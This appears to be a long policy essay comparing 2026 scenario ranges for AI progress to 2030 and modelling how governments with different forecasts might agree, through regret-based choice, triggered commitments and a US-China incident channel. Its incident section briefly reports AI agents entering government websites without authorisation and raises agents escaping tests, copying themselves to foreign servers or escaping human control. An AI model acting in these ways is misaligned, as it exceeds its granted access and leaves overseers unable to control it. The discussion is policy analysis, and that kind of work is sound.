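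Governments take part in the Safety Report through an expert advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China, India and the EU. The panel comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what goes into it. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line, which takes longer but makes the result harder for a government to disown.

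The Safety Report states in its disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported its development. When journalists write that some 30 countries and organisations "backed" the report, they mean support for the process and the nomination of experts, not agreement with its account of 2030.

The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Bengio confirmed this to Time in February 2026 and said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department, which had been involved in the first edition, did not answer Time's questions about the decision, so it is unclear whether the government objected to the content or, as with other international bodies it has left, to the idea of a joint assessment. American scientists still contributed to the report.

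### The UN panel gives a direction without dates

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with a mandate to assess the science but not prescribe policy, according to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The panel's 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, the Associated Press reported. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

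The panel published its first findings in July 2026, shortly before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). On recent progress its members are clear. They write that improvement has not slowed down and may be accelerating, and they cite several measures:

- On Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 tests, the best score has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before.
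- METR's time horizons doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024, and every 4.6 months since.
- The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

They add that if the trend in time horizons continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

The panel has much less to say about the future. Its members list developments for the short, medium and long term, but they don't say how many years each term lasts or how likely any development is.

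| Term | What the panel lists |
|---|---|
| Short | Larger models, widespread use of reasoning models, early agents doing real tasks |
| Medium | Models that understand cause and effect, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robots, mature tools for seeing how models work, established governance frameworks |
| Long | Agents that organise and improve themselves, exponential acceleration, AI as an economic actor, convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology |

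The United Nations panel describes a sequence rather than a range of scenarios. It expects one stage to follow another, "ultimately" reaching self-improving systems, while the OECD's scenarios are alternatives, of which at most one can describe 2030. The panel mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles but doesn't describe a future in which they halt progress. A government that expected the long term to begin in 2029 and one that expected it to begin in 2080 could both accept the panel's list.

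Some of the stages are also hard to use as forecasts. Reasoning models were already widely used by July 2026, so part of the short term had arrived before the panel described it. The medium term includes established governance frameworks, which depend on government decisions as well as technical progress. The panel places self-improving agents in the long term, but it reports elsewhere that developers already use AI to generate 75% of their new code and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress.

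The panel does give a numerical range for the economy. Cautious estimates are that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while intermediate ones are that national income will be 5–7% higher after a decade. In one model of full automation, output rises tenfold, but wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero.

The panel also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. Their median forecast for annual US productivity growth by 2030 was about 1.2%, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement about growth was between people considering the same AI scenario, so a range that covers only AI capabilities, like the OECD's, leaves most of it unresolved.

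The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has an even broader disclaimer than the OECD. The panel says the findings in its *Preliminary Report* do not represent the views of the UN or any government, and reflect a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. Its central warning, as given on the report's web page, is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel's next annual report is to inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and could add the dates missing from this one.

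### Britain's scenarios leave out a standstill

National governments produce scenario ranges too. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has produced two. Officials drew up the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, after consulting more than 70 experts. They didn't publish it until April 2025, after the first reasoning models had come out.

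The officials began with five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 possible combinations. The officials removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts chose the five they found most diverse and informative rather than the five most likely. The officials left out any largely benign future because they wanted every scenario to give policymakers a problem to solve.

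Of the five scenarios from 2023, "AI Disappoints" scores lowest for capability, at 1 out of 5. AI still improves somewhat in this scenario, but more slowly than many people expected, and investors start looking for the next big thing. Two other scenarios score 5. In one, anyone can get hold of powerful but unpredictable models, and in the other, a few companies control systems so general that nobody can test them for every use.

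The Government Office for Science published its new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. Officials developed it with the AI Security Institute and DSIT, and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. It contains five narratives on three trajectories.

| Trajectory by 2030 | What AI can do | Narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | *Slow Burn*: limited use, little disruption. *Open Frontier*: widely available models, considerable job losses, harms that are hard to contain |
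| Progress has continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | *Augmented Growth*: people keep a role in most tasks, and the economy booms. *Transformation Economy*: AI replaces many workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Progress has taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | *Take-Off*: strong growth, widespread job losses, and AI that does not behave as intended |

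Two narratives can share a trajectory and still require different policies. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but Britain faces considerable job losses and serious misuse only in Open Frontier. The OECD's scenarios include much less about such effects, because Hobbs and colleagues focused mainly on what AI will be able to do.

Progress does not stall in any of the British trajectories. The Government Office for Science states as a finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and adds that companies could gain from finding new ways to build AI into products even after a sharp slowdown. Its officials had newer evidence than the OECD, including the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026. They also had a different purpose, which was to test government policy, and a world in which AI stays as it is might not test it much. But a stall could severely test some policies,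 for instance if investors had paid for data centres that nobody needed.

Officials excluded likelihoods from the new set, for a more principled reason than the OECD's. They distinguish risk from uncertainty, and hold that more data or calculated probabilities can't resolve uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor object to probabilities of AI risk on similar grounds. But the officials still make some judgments of likelihood. They call it "clear" that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, and they think AI will likely be more autonomous by then. By leaving out a standstill, they also treat it as too unlikely, or too uninteresting, to plan for.

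The new set opens with the words "This is not a statement of policy." In the foreword, the government's chief scientific adviser hopes that every department will use it as a shared baseline for long-term planning. It could therefore influence British policy more than any of the international assessments, without committing the government to a view.

### The ranges compared

| Assessment | Published | Evidence up to | Lowest case | Highest case | Probabilities | Status |
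|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | April 2025 | Autumn 2023 | AI improves, but slowly | Highly capable general AI | None | Advice to policymakers |
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | February 2026 | October 2025 | Progress stalls | Human level or above in cognitive work, with superintelligence as a variant | None, but the experts expected the middle cases | Working paper, not an official view |
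| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | Late 2025 | Progress slows or reaches a plateau | Dramatic acceleration | None | Independent experts, not the view of governments |
| Government Office for Science, second set | June 2026 | At least February 2026 | Progress slows | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Out of scope | Not a statement of policy |
| United Nations panel | July 2026 | Spring 2026 | None described | Self-improving agents, undated | None for its trajectories | Independent scientists, not the view of the UN or governments |

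The assessments agree most about the upper end of the range. All of them include very capable AI by 2030, except the UN panel's list, which gives no dates. The three 2026 assessments that look ahead to 2030 also allow for a dramatic acceleration. There is more disagreement about the lower end, where the slowest scenario ranges from no further progress to slow improvement, and the UN panel includes no slow scenario.

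The agreement among these assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them draw on many of the same people and data. Bengio advised the OECD, chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The AI Security Institute supplied one of the OECD's nine experts, helped write Britain's new scenarios and hosts the Safety Report's secretariat. METR's time horizons appear in the OECD, British and UN documents, so an error in that series would affect all three.

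## Whether a shared range narrows the disagreement or hides it

Governments that accept the same scenario range agree about which futures are possible, but they may still disagree about how likely each one is and what to do. Negotiators mostly need agreement about what to do, so a shared range is useful to them if it brings the governments' probability estimates closer together or gives governments a way to choose a policy despite the differences.

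### One range, two sets of weights

Suppose States A and B both accept the OECD's four scenarios for 2030. They are considering a policy that costs 1, prevents a loss of 10 if progress accelerates, and achieves nothing otherwise.

| Scenario | State A's weight | State B's weight | Loss the policy prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Progress slows | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
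| Progress continues | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Progress accelerates | 0.40 | 0.05 | 10 |

The policy is worth 0.40 × 10 = 4 to State A and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to State B. Their ministers could sign a joint statement that all four futures are plausible and still make opposite decisions.

The range would change State B's decision only if it ruled out weights below the action threshold of 0.10. An assessment could do that without giving a single number. If its experts concluded that the probability of acceleration was at least 0.15, State A could stay at 0.40, but State B would have to either raise its estimate and adopt the policy or say openly that it rejected the finding. A more expensive policy would require a higher minimum. If the policy cost 3, the threshold would be 0.30, and State B could accept the 0.15 minimum and still decline.

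Removing a scenario from the slow end of the range can leave a state's decision unchanged. Britain's 2026 scenarios do not include a stall. If State B also dropped the stall and spread its 0.35 probability over the other three scenarios in proportion to their weights, the probability of acceleration would rise from 0.05 to 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077, and State B would still decline.

A range can help a government more if it includes a future the government had overlooked. Suppose State B had never considered acceleration and gives it a weight of 0.05 after reading the OECD's paper. The full policy still isn't worth its cost. But the cheap preparation described earlier, which costs 0.2 and brings a gain of 9 if rapid progress comes, is worthwhile if the probability of rapid progress is above about 0.02. State B would therefore start hiring experts and drafting legal powers.

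Agreement on weights isn't enough either, as the earlier example of two governments quarrelling over a halt to training showed.

### Deciding by regret

The best argument for a range without weights is that governments can sometimes choose a policy without using weights. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a way to do this in 1951. For each option and each possible future, a government works out its *regret*, which is how much worse off that option would leave it than the best option for that future. It then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

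| Decision | Regret if progress stalls, slows or continues | Regret if progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If both states follow this rule, both adopt the policy, however they weight the scenarios. They need to agree only on the list of scenarios and on what the policy would cost and achieve in each. Britain makes an informal version of this argument when it justifies investing in AI as an asymmetric bet.

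The rule is less neutral than it looks. In this example it recommends any policy that would prevent a loss of more than twice its cost if progress accelerated, which is the same choice a government would make if it put the chance of acceleration at 50%. State B puts the chance at 5%, so its finance minister could fairly ask why it should pay 1 for something it values at 0.5. State B would have a good reason to follow the rule if it didn't trust its own estimate, but a government that does trust its estimate has no obvious reason to.

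The rule also changes what the governments argue about. It gives a scenario with a 1% chance as much weight as one with a 60% chance, so the result depends on which scenarios are in the range and how bad they are. If State B persuaded the others to remove acceleration from the range, declining would carry no regret and neither state would adopt the policy. If it failed, it could still dispute the size of the loss. The policy prevents half of the loss, so under the rule the states would adopt it only if the loss is above 4. If State B could get the estimate down from 20 to 3, both states would decline.

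Supporters of the policy could do the same by adding a superintelligence scenario with a loss of 200, and the rule would then justify spending up to 50. Opponents might respond with a scenario in which the policy lets a hostile rival win, at an extra loss of 12. Adopting the policy would then carry a possible regret of 13, more than the original 9, so under the rule both states should decline.

The existing ranges offer little protection against this. Hobbs and colleagues say that the OECD's four scenarios and eight variants don't cover every plausible outcome, so a government can always propose another. The scenarios also give little information about the damage in each future, which the rule needs most. Negotiators could agree to leave out any scenario below some minimum probability, but then they would be arguing about weights again.

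### What governments do with the ranges

Hobbs and colleagues advise policymakers to consider the full range of trajectories. Governments that repeat a range are much easier to find than governments that have changed a decision because of one.

Britain provides the clearest evidence that governments use such scenarios. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test their policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. For the 2026 set, it suggests that policy teams consider what each scenario would mean for their own area, make contingency plans, and choose early warning signs. But the foreword and summary of the 2026 set don't name a policy that changed because of the scenarios. A department could test its plan against the "Take-Off" scenario, find that the plan fails, and keep it anyway because the department considers Take-Off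 unlikely.

The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page last updated in June 2026, repeats that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers should adopt appropriate risk management practices. That would be just as sensible if only one of these futures were possible, so the range doesn't seem to have influenced the advice much. But the page is a short summary for the public, and Australian officials may use the range more seriously elsewhere.

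The European Commission picked one future to support its case for gigafactories, then fell back on a range when scientists attacked von der Leyen's forecast. A range lets a government in that position retreat from a bold forecast without saying what it now believes.

At the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered its preliminary report as a "common scientific starting point" for the Geneva talks of July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch, telling governments "do not wait", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. In describing the evidence problem, the panel again makes the argument from lead time, that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This should persuade State A, but State B could accept the argument and still find that the policy's drawbacks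 outweigh its benefits.

The ranges may still have some influence. Governments often keep their stress tests private, and an official who has read four scenarios may ask better questions in an unrecorded meeting. But public evidence that a range has brought two governments closer on a policy would have to include a decision that at least one of them would otherwise have made differently. The British and Australian documents don't describe such a decision.

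A scenario exercise may be most useful for its account of the slower futures. The Government Office for Science finds that AI could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements, for instance through cyberattacks, misuse of its scientific abilities or people's dependence on it. Suppose the policy would also prevent a loss of 1 if progress slows or continues. State B gives those two scenarios a combined weight of 0.60, so this benefit adds 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 to the policy's value, bringing the total to 1.1. State B therefore adopts the policy without changing its mind about acceleration.

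### The case against leaving out probabilities

Climate scientists have had this argument too. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* that policymakers can't judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its probability, and that if experts won't estimate it, less knowledgeable readers will do it themselves.

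The AI ranges show why he was worried. A busy official may treat every scenario as equally likely. The OECD has four scenarios, which would give acceleration a 25% chance. Britain's 2026 set has five narratives on three trajectories, so Take-Off would get 20% if the official counted narratives and 33% if they counted trajectories. All three figures are above State B's threshold, so State B might adopt the policy only because of how the writers had divided the possible futures into scenarios.

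Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the emissions scenarios, replied to Schneider in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements, whereas the future of a society depends on choices people have not yet made, so invented probabilities would only present opinion as science. Their point also applies to AI. A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't treat the chance of a stall as a fact about the world, because that chance depends partly on its decision.

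The AI scenarios also overlap, which makes it hard to attach probabilities to them, because probabilities make sense only for outcomes that exclude one another. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another. If progress accelerates until 2028 and then stops, people could reasonably disagree about which of the OECD's scenarios had come true. Assessors could instead ask experts how likely AI is to have a specific capability by a specific date, such as completing a stated month-long software project by mid-2030, and publish all the answers instead of an average. Each government could then see how unusual its own estimate was.

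A document without numbers can still express probabilities in words. Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each scenario. Against a stall, they write that some algorithmic advances are likely by 2030 and that larger models are still likely to bring at least some improvement. Anyone who accepts both statements must put the chance of a complete stall below 50%, but a reader can't tell whether Hobbs and colleagues would put it at 45% or 5%.

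In 1951, American intelligence officers agreed to describe a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility" without noticing that they disagreed about how likely it was. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. He recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%.

International AI assessments contain many statements that governments with different expectations can all accept. The 2026 Safety Report describes the trajectory of AI as "deeply uncertain", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). According to dpa-AFX, Yoshua Bengio said at the launch of the UN panel's report that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. A government that puts the probability of such harm at 0.05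 can agree with him as readily as one that puts it at 0.40, since neither has a guarantee, and only a government that puts it at zero would object.

The OECD and the Safety Report include almost every outcome, even extreme ones, so a government can find its own expectation in the range whether it is an optimist, a pessimist or a sceptic. The best-known criticism of scientific consensus reports is nearly the opposite. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues warned that seeking agreement draws attention to the expected outcome and can play down extreme ones. Their main example was the climate panel's projected range for sea-level rise, which left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists understood them too poorly.

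Still, this inclusiveness has some merit. When the UK government published the interim Safety Report in 2024, it said that the approach was deliberately open to different views and that the text identified areas of consensus, uncertainty and dissent. A reader learns more from an honest account of a dispute than from a compromise that hides it. Governments might also refuse to take part in an assessment that contradicted their forecasts. But an account of dissent is much more informative if it gives the number of experts who hold each view. Hobbs and colleagues report that "some" of the experts they consulted found superintelligence plausible by 2030, which could mean two people or six.

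### How quickly the OECD's range aged

METR's measurements soon overtook the OECD's curves, partly because Hobbs and colleagues start the curves at 137 minutes, although they give a figure of 217 minutes for GPT-5 in the same annex. Starting from 217 minutes in August 2025, their fastest curve would reach 12 hours in late July 2026 instead of at the end of the year, which is still about five months after a model reached that level.

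These comparisons all use a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5 could manage only 26-minute tasks, about an eighth as long. The two horizons had been doubling at the same pace, so the 80% horizon trails by about three doublings, or about 21 months if both double every seven months and 12 months if they double every four. Those are roughly the slowest and fastest rates in the UN panel's findings, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). A health ministry that needs reliable systems should therefore expect each OECD scenario one to two years later than a defence ministry should if its concern is hackers who can retry failed attacks.

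Readers of the OECD's paper can easily confuse the two rates, because Hobbs and colleagues use the 50% rate for the task lengths in their scenario descriptions and the 80% rate for their chart of the four curves.

| Measurement | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, August 2025 | 217 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Level at which the OECD's stalling scenario stops | 4 hours | About 52 minutes, if it is double GPT-5's level |
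| Best model on METR's tasks, February 2026 | 12 hours | Nearly an hour and a half, if the ratio is the same as for GPT-5 |
| Research work at OpenAI, October 2026 | Slightly under half of tasks lasting two to four hours succeed | 16 minutes |

AI had probably passed the stalling level on METR's tasks by February 2026, at both the 50% and 80% success rates, but eight months later it had not clearly passed that level on real research work at either rate. Naam's figure of 16 minutes is shorter than what GPT-5 managed on METR's tasks in 2025. So the choice between benchmarks and real work affects the answer at least as much as the choice of success rate.

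In the real-work figures, OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. The OECD based its scenarios on benchmarks, so testing them only against office work would be unfair. A sceptical government could still reasonably use the October figures to argue that AI is far less useful than the benchmark curve suggests.

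A curve that extends the early 80% trend to 2030 may be too steep. The 80% horizon grew about thirteenfold, from about 2 minutes for GPT-4o to 26 minutes for GPT-5. Nearly all of that growth was between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found little difference in difficulty, so later doublings may be harder.

New evidence also bears on the causes Hobbs and colleagues gave for each scenario. They were unsure whether AI would speed up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI, though it thinks the speed-up itself could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Both findings support the accelerating scenario and count against the OECD's scenario of a stall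 that begins soon after 2025.

Hobbs and colleagues were equally unsure whether training on problems with checkable answers would help AI with other work. The 2026 evidence on this question is less favourable to rapid progress. METR's November tests found that models still lag on tasks that need judgment, and Sayash Kapoor said this did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America. If AI research depends on choosing good questions, that weakness could slow the feedback loop.

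One year of fast progress doesn't show which scenario will hold in 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. But it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies use such a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning that they can no longer increase it quickly.

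There may not be a fact about whether progress is accelerating. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that a benchmark can usually rank two models but can't measure how many times better one is. One extra point might reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. "Slows" and "accelerates" only make sense on a scale with equal steps. Two governments could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about which of the OECD's scenarios they were in.

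The UN panel plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues between its annual reports, which should help keep its evidence current. But newer evidence has little effect on a range that doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, because "all four scenarios are plausible" can remain true even when new findings make acceleration much more likely.

Suppose State A puts the probability that AI progress will accelerate at 0.40, State B puts it at 0.05, and each wants a policy if its own estimate is above 0.10. Then a new finding appears that is three times as likely if progress is going to accelerate as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, State A should raise its estimate to about 0.67 and State B to about 0.14. Measured by the gap between their estimates, their disagreement grows from 0.35 to 0.53, but both states now want the policy because State B's estimate has passed 0.10.

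## Agreements that do not need a shared forecast

Two states can disagree about whether such a finding will ever be made and still agree on what to do if it is. This kind of agreement is a *triggered commitment*, a promise to take a specified measure if a specified capability or event is observed.

### Paying only if the danger appears

In the joint policy that States A and B have been negotiating, each pays a cost *c* of 1, and together they prevent a share *e* of a loss *L* of 20. Suppose they now promise to pay only once a stated capability appears, and that it appears only if progress is rapid. A state that gives rapid progress a probability *p* then expects to gain

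p × (eL − c).

Here p multiplies both the cost and the benefit, so it affects how much a state gains but not whether it gains. Both states gain whenever e is above c/L = 1/20 = 0.05, even if one of them thinks rapid progress is very unlikely.

Waiting usually makes a policy less effective. Suppose late action prevents a fifth of the loss instead of half. State A then gains 0.40 × (4 − 1) = 1.2 and State B gains 0.05 × (4 − 1) = 0.15. State B would have lost 0.5 by acting at once, but it accepts this promise without a side payment.

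| Arrangement | Gain to State A | Gain to State B |
|---|---|---|
| Both act now | 3 | −0.5 |
| Both act at the trigger, and late action prevents a fifth of the loss | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Both also spend 0.2 now on preparation, so that action at the trigger still prevents half of the loss | 3.4 | 0.25 |

State A would much rather have the immediate agreement, which is worth 3 to it. The two states together would gain 2.5 by acting now and only 1.35 by waiting, so they should wait only if they can't arrange a payment. But if hiring staff and drafting legal powers in advance keeps the policy fully effective, State A does better by waiting than with an immediate agreement, because it avoids the cost of the policy in the futures where nothing happens.

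The result assumes that both states can observe the trigger, keep the promise, and agree on the size of the loss. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If State B thought it would lose only 3 from rapid progress, late action would reduce that loss by 0.6 but impose a loss of 1, so State B would refuse whatever its forecast.

The promise is easier to keep than an immediate agreement. State B had a motive to cheat on an immediate agreement because it valued the benefit at only 0.5. Once the trigger has convinced State B that progress is rapid, it would save 1 by cheating but lose 4.

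Triggered commitments can work despite a disagreement about forecasts, but they don't resolve a conflict of interest, such as when one state has a valuable lead. In the earlier example, where State A's lead was worth 12.5 if progress was rapid, State A would lose 13.5 by keeping the promise and avoid a loss of 4, so keeping it would not be worthwhile at any value of p.

### Choosing a trigger

Real triggers also go off when there is no danger. Suppose the capability always appears if progress is rapid, but sometimes appears if progress is slow. State B thinks slow progress has a probability of 0.95, so it worries mostly about false alarms, and the promise is worthwhile for it only if the chance of a false alarm under slow progress is below about 16%. State A gains even if that false alarm is certain. Given their forecasts, the worried state would probably propose a sensitive trigger and the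 sceptical state a strict one.

The same 16% false-alarm limit determines whether State B keeps its word. State B will find late action worthwhile only if it puts the probability of rapid progress at 0.25 or more after the trigger goes off. Its estimate starts at 0.05, so the trigger must be at least 6.3 times as likely to go off if progress is rapid as if it is not. A trigger with a false-alarm rate above 16% cannot meet that requirement.

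Current measurements are a poor trigger for commitments about advanced capabilities. METR's main set of tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so two governments that promised to act when AI reached a one-month horizon could not use it to tell whether that had happened. METR's newer, longer tasks help, but some need human judges, and the two governments would have to agree on who they are.

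Companies may also develop a capability long before outsiders learn of it. Governments could place independent monitors inside the laboratories, as Anthropic has proposed. China has not proposed this and relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But outside testers can examine only the models they receive. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so Americans can download and study them, but Chinese experts can't do the same with the leading American models. Beijing would therefore have more reason than Washington to fear that the other side had passed the trigger in secret.

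AI may also reach a dangerous level before the agreed policy takes effect. Suppose the policy takes a year to put in place. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in that year, so the trigger has to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. If they double every seven months, the trigger can be set at a little under a third of that level. Two states that expected different speeds would therefore disagree about where to set the trigger, even though the agreement was meant to avoid an argument about speed. They could adopt the lower trigger, but it would probably produce more false alarms.

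AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A promise to begin consultations would be useless in that time, so the governments would need to have agreed beforehand who calls whom and what evidence the caller offers.

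Finally, the states may disagree about whether the trigger condition has been met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a condition anyone can check usually measures risk less accurately, because progress in research or in society's resilience is hard to establish beyond dispute. Companies with money at stake will also work to meet the letter of a condition, whatever its purpose. Finke is discussing conditions for ending a limit, but conditions for starting one have the same problem. For example, a threshold for computing power is easy to state but is a poor measure of danger, while governments could argue for years about whether a system is "able to escape human control", which is close to what they care about.

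### Response levels in place of one red line

In an article of 28 September 2026, days after the summit that set up the US-China dialogue, Liu Chong argued against seeking a single red line between safe and unsafe AI because the technology develops too fast for a fixed boundary. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, he wants the two countries to track how risks change and match their response to the current level of risk. Liu directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is linked to China's Ministry of State Security, so his views are some evidence of what Chinese officials are prepared to discuss.

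Liu would start with vocabulary. He wants governments, companies and researchers in both countries to mean the same thing by three judgments:

- how much autonomy in a model is dangerous
- when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident
- when developers should slow or stop training

He wants the countries to maintain a minimum of joint risk management that could continue even if competition intensified. He doesn't ask them to adopt the same AI policy or share model parameters and core technology. He also asks American companies to disclose more, since most of their advanced models are closed to outsiders.

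Applied to the example, Liu's approach replaces one large triggered commitment with several small ones. The states might notify each other at the first level, test jointly at the second and restrict training at the third. A false alarm at the first level would do almost no harm, so State B could accept a sensitive trigger there and insist on a strict one for the third. The early levels would also give both governments practice at deciding together whether a trigger had been met, before much depended on the answer.

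But the third of Liu's judgments amounts to a red line. A government that refuses to define in advance when training must stop will not find it easier to do so once its rival has a finished model in the laboratory. A ladder of responses also gives a reluctant state more chances to stall, because it can dispute each step. Liu's approach is probably most useful for the lower steps, where the states need a common definition more than they need trust.

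### What counts as an incident

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents still has no public definition of an incident. When Scott Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, they discussed notification of major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. That description leaves open who decides whether an incident meets the threshold.

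Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on which incidents would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

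The choice of test affects which incidents of 2026 would count. The OpenAI agents that entered US government websites would meet Triolo's test, but would meet Chan's only if they did serious damage. The intrusion into an Australian government portal would not meet Triolo's test either, because it happened in neither country. Yet Chinese officials might learn more about the reliability of American models from that intrusion than from a hospital failure caused by an ordinary software bug.

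Sisson's distinction is important for preventing escalation, but the victim of an intrusion often can't make it, because an agent that escaped from a test and one on a military mission may leave similar traces. The government of the country the agent came from is best placed to explain what happened, but only if the company has told it. Triolo therefore thinks both governments need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on a threshold for telling each other. He adds that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

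Public health offers a model for such a threshold. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) recommends comparing AI risk to disease rather than to weapons. Under the International Health Regulations, a country asks four questions about an unusual outbreak: whether its effects are serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Countries must always report a few diseases, including smallpox.

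An AI agreement modelled on the rules for reporting disease outbreaks could always require governments to report an agent that entered a nuclear command system or copied itself to a foreign server, and use general questions to decide which other incidents must be reported. Governments have sometimes reported outbreaks late to protect their trade or reputation, and they would have similar reasons to hide an AI failure.

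### Measures worth taking in every future

States don't need a trigger for no-regret measures like those that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, has sorted proposed measures for Europe by the futures in which each is worth taking. Unlike the OECD, it also gives probabilities for its three projections of AI progress over 36 months. In *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), last updated on 6 August, its experts give a plateau a 5% chance, progress at the current pace 50% and accelerated progress 45%. They define the projections by the speed of technical progress alone and treat policy and adoption as consequences.

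| Category | Worth taking if | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Any projection comes true | 20 | Mandatory monitoring and reporting, AI competence centres in public administration, a reskilling platform |
| Conditional, 95% | Progress continues or accelerates | 8 | An early warning system, defences against AI-powered cyberattacks, international coordination on AI safety |
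| Accelerated only, 45% | Progress accelerates | 5 | Rapid intervention mechanisms, plans for sudden mass unemployment, emergency fiscal measures |

Mandatory monitoring is the most useful no-regret measure for a triggered commitment, because governments need it to notice the trigger. But the early warning system is a conditional measure, and the mechanisms for intervening quickly are worthwhile only if progress accelerates. A government that took only the no-regret measures could detect rapid progress but would be poorly equipped to respond to it.

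International coordination on safety isn't a no-regret measure in this sorting either. That hardly matters to appliedAI, which thinks there is a 95% chance that the coordination will be needed. But if both of State B's slow scenarios count as a plateau, State B gives the other two a combined probability of only 0.25. It could accept all 33 classifications and still think the eight conditional measures are unlikely to be needed.

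Whether the 20 measures are no-regret also depends on what they cost and who pays. They include government contracts for European start-ups and research into new AI architectures, and a government could easily come to regret the expense of either. Other countries may also see the measures as less harmless, since one aim is to make Europe less dependent on foreign models.

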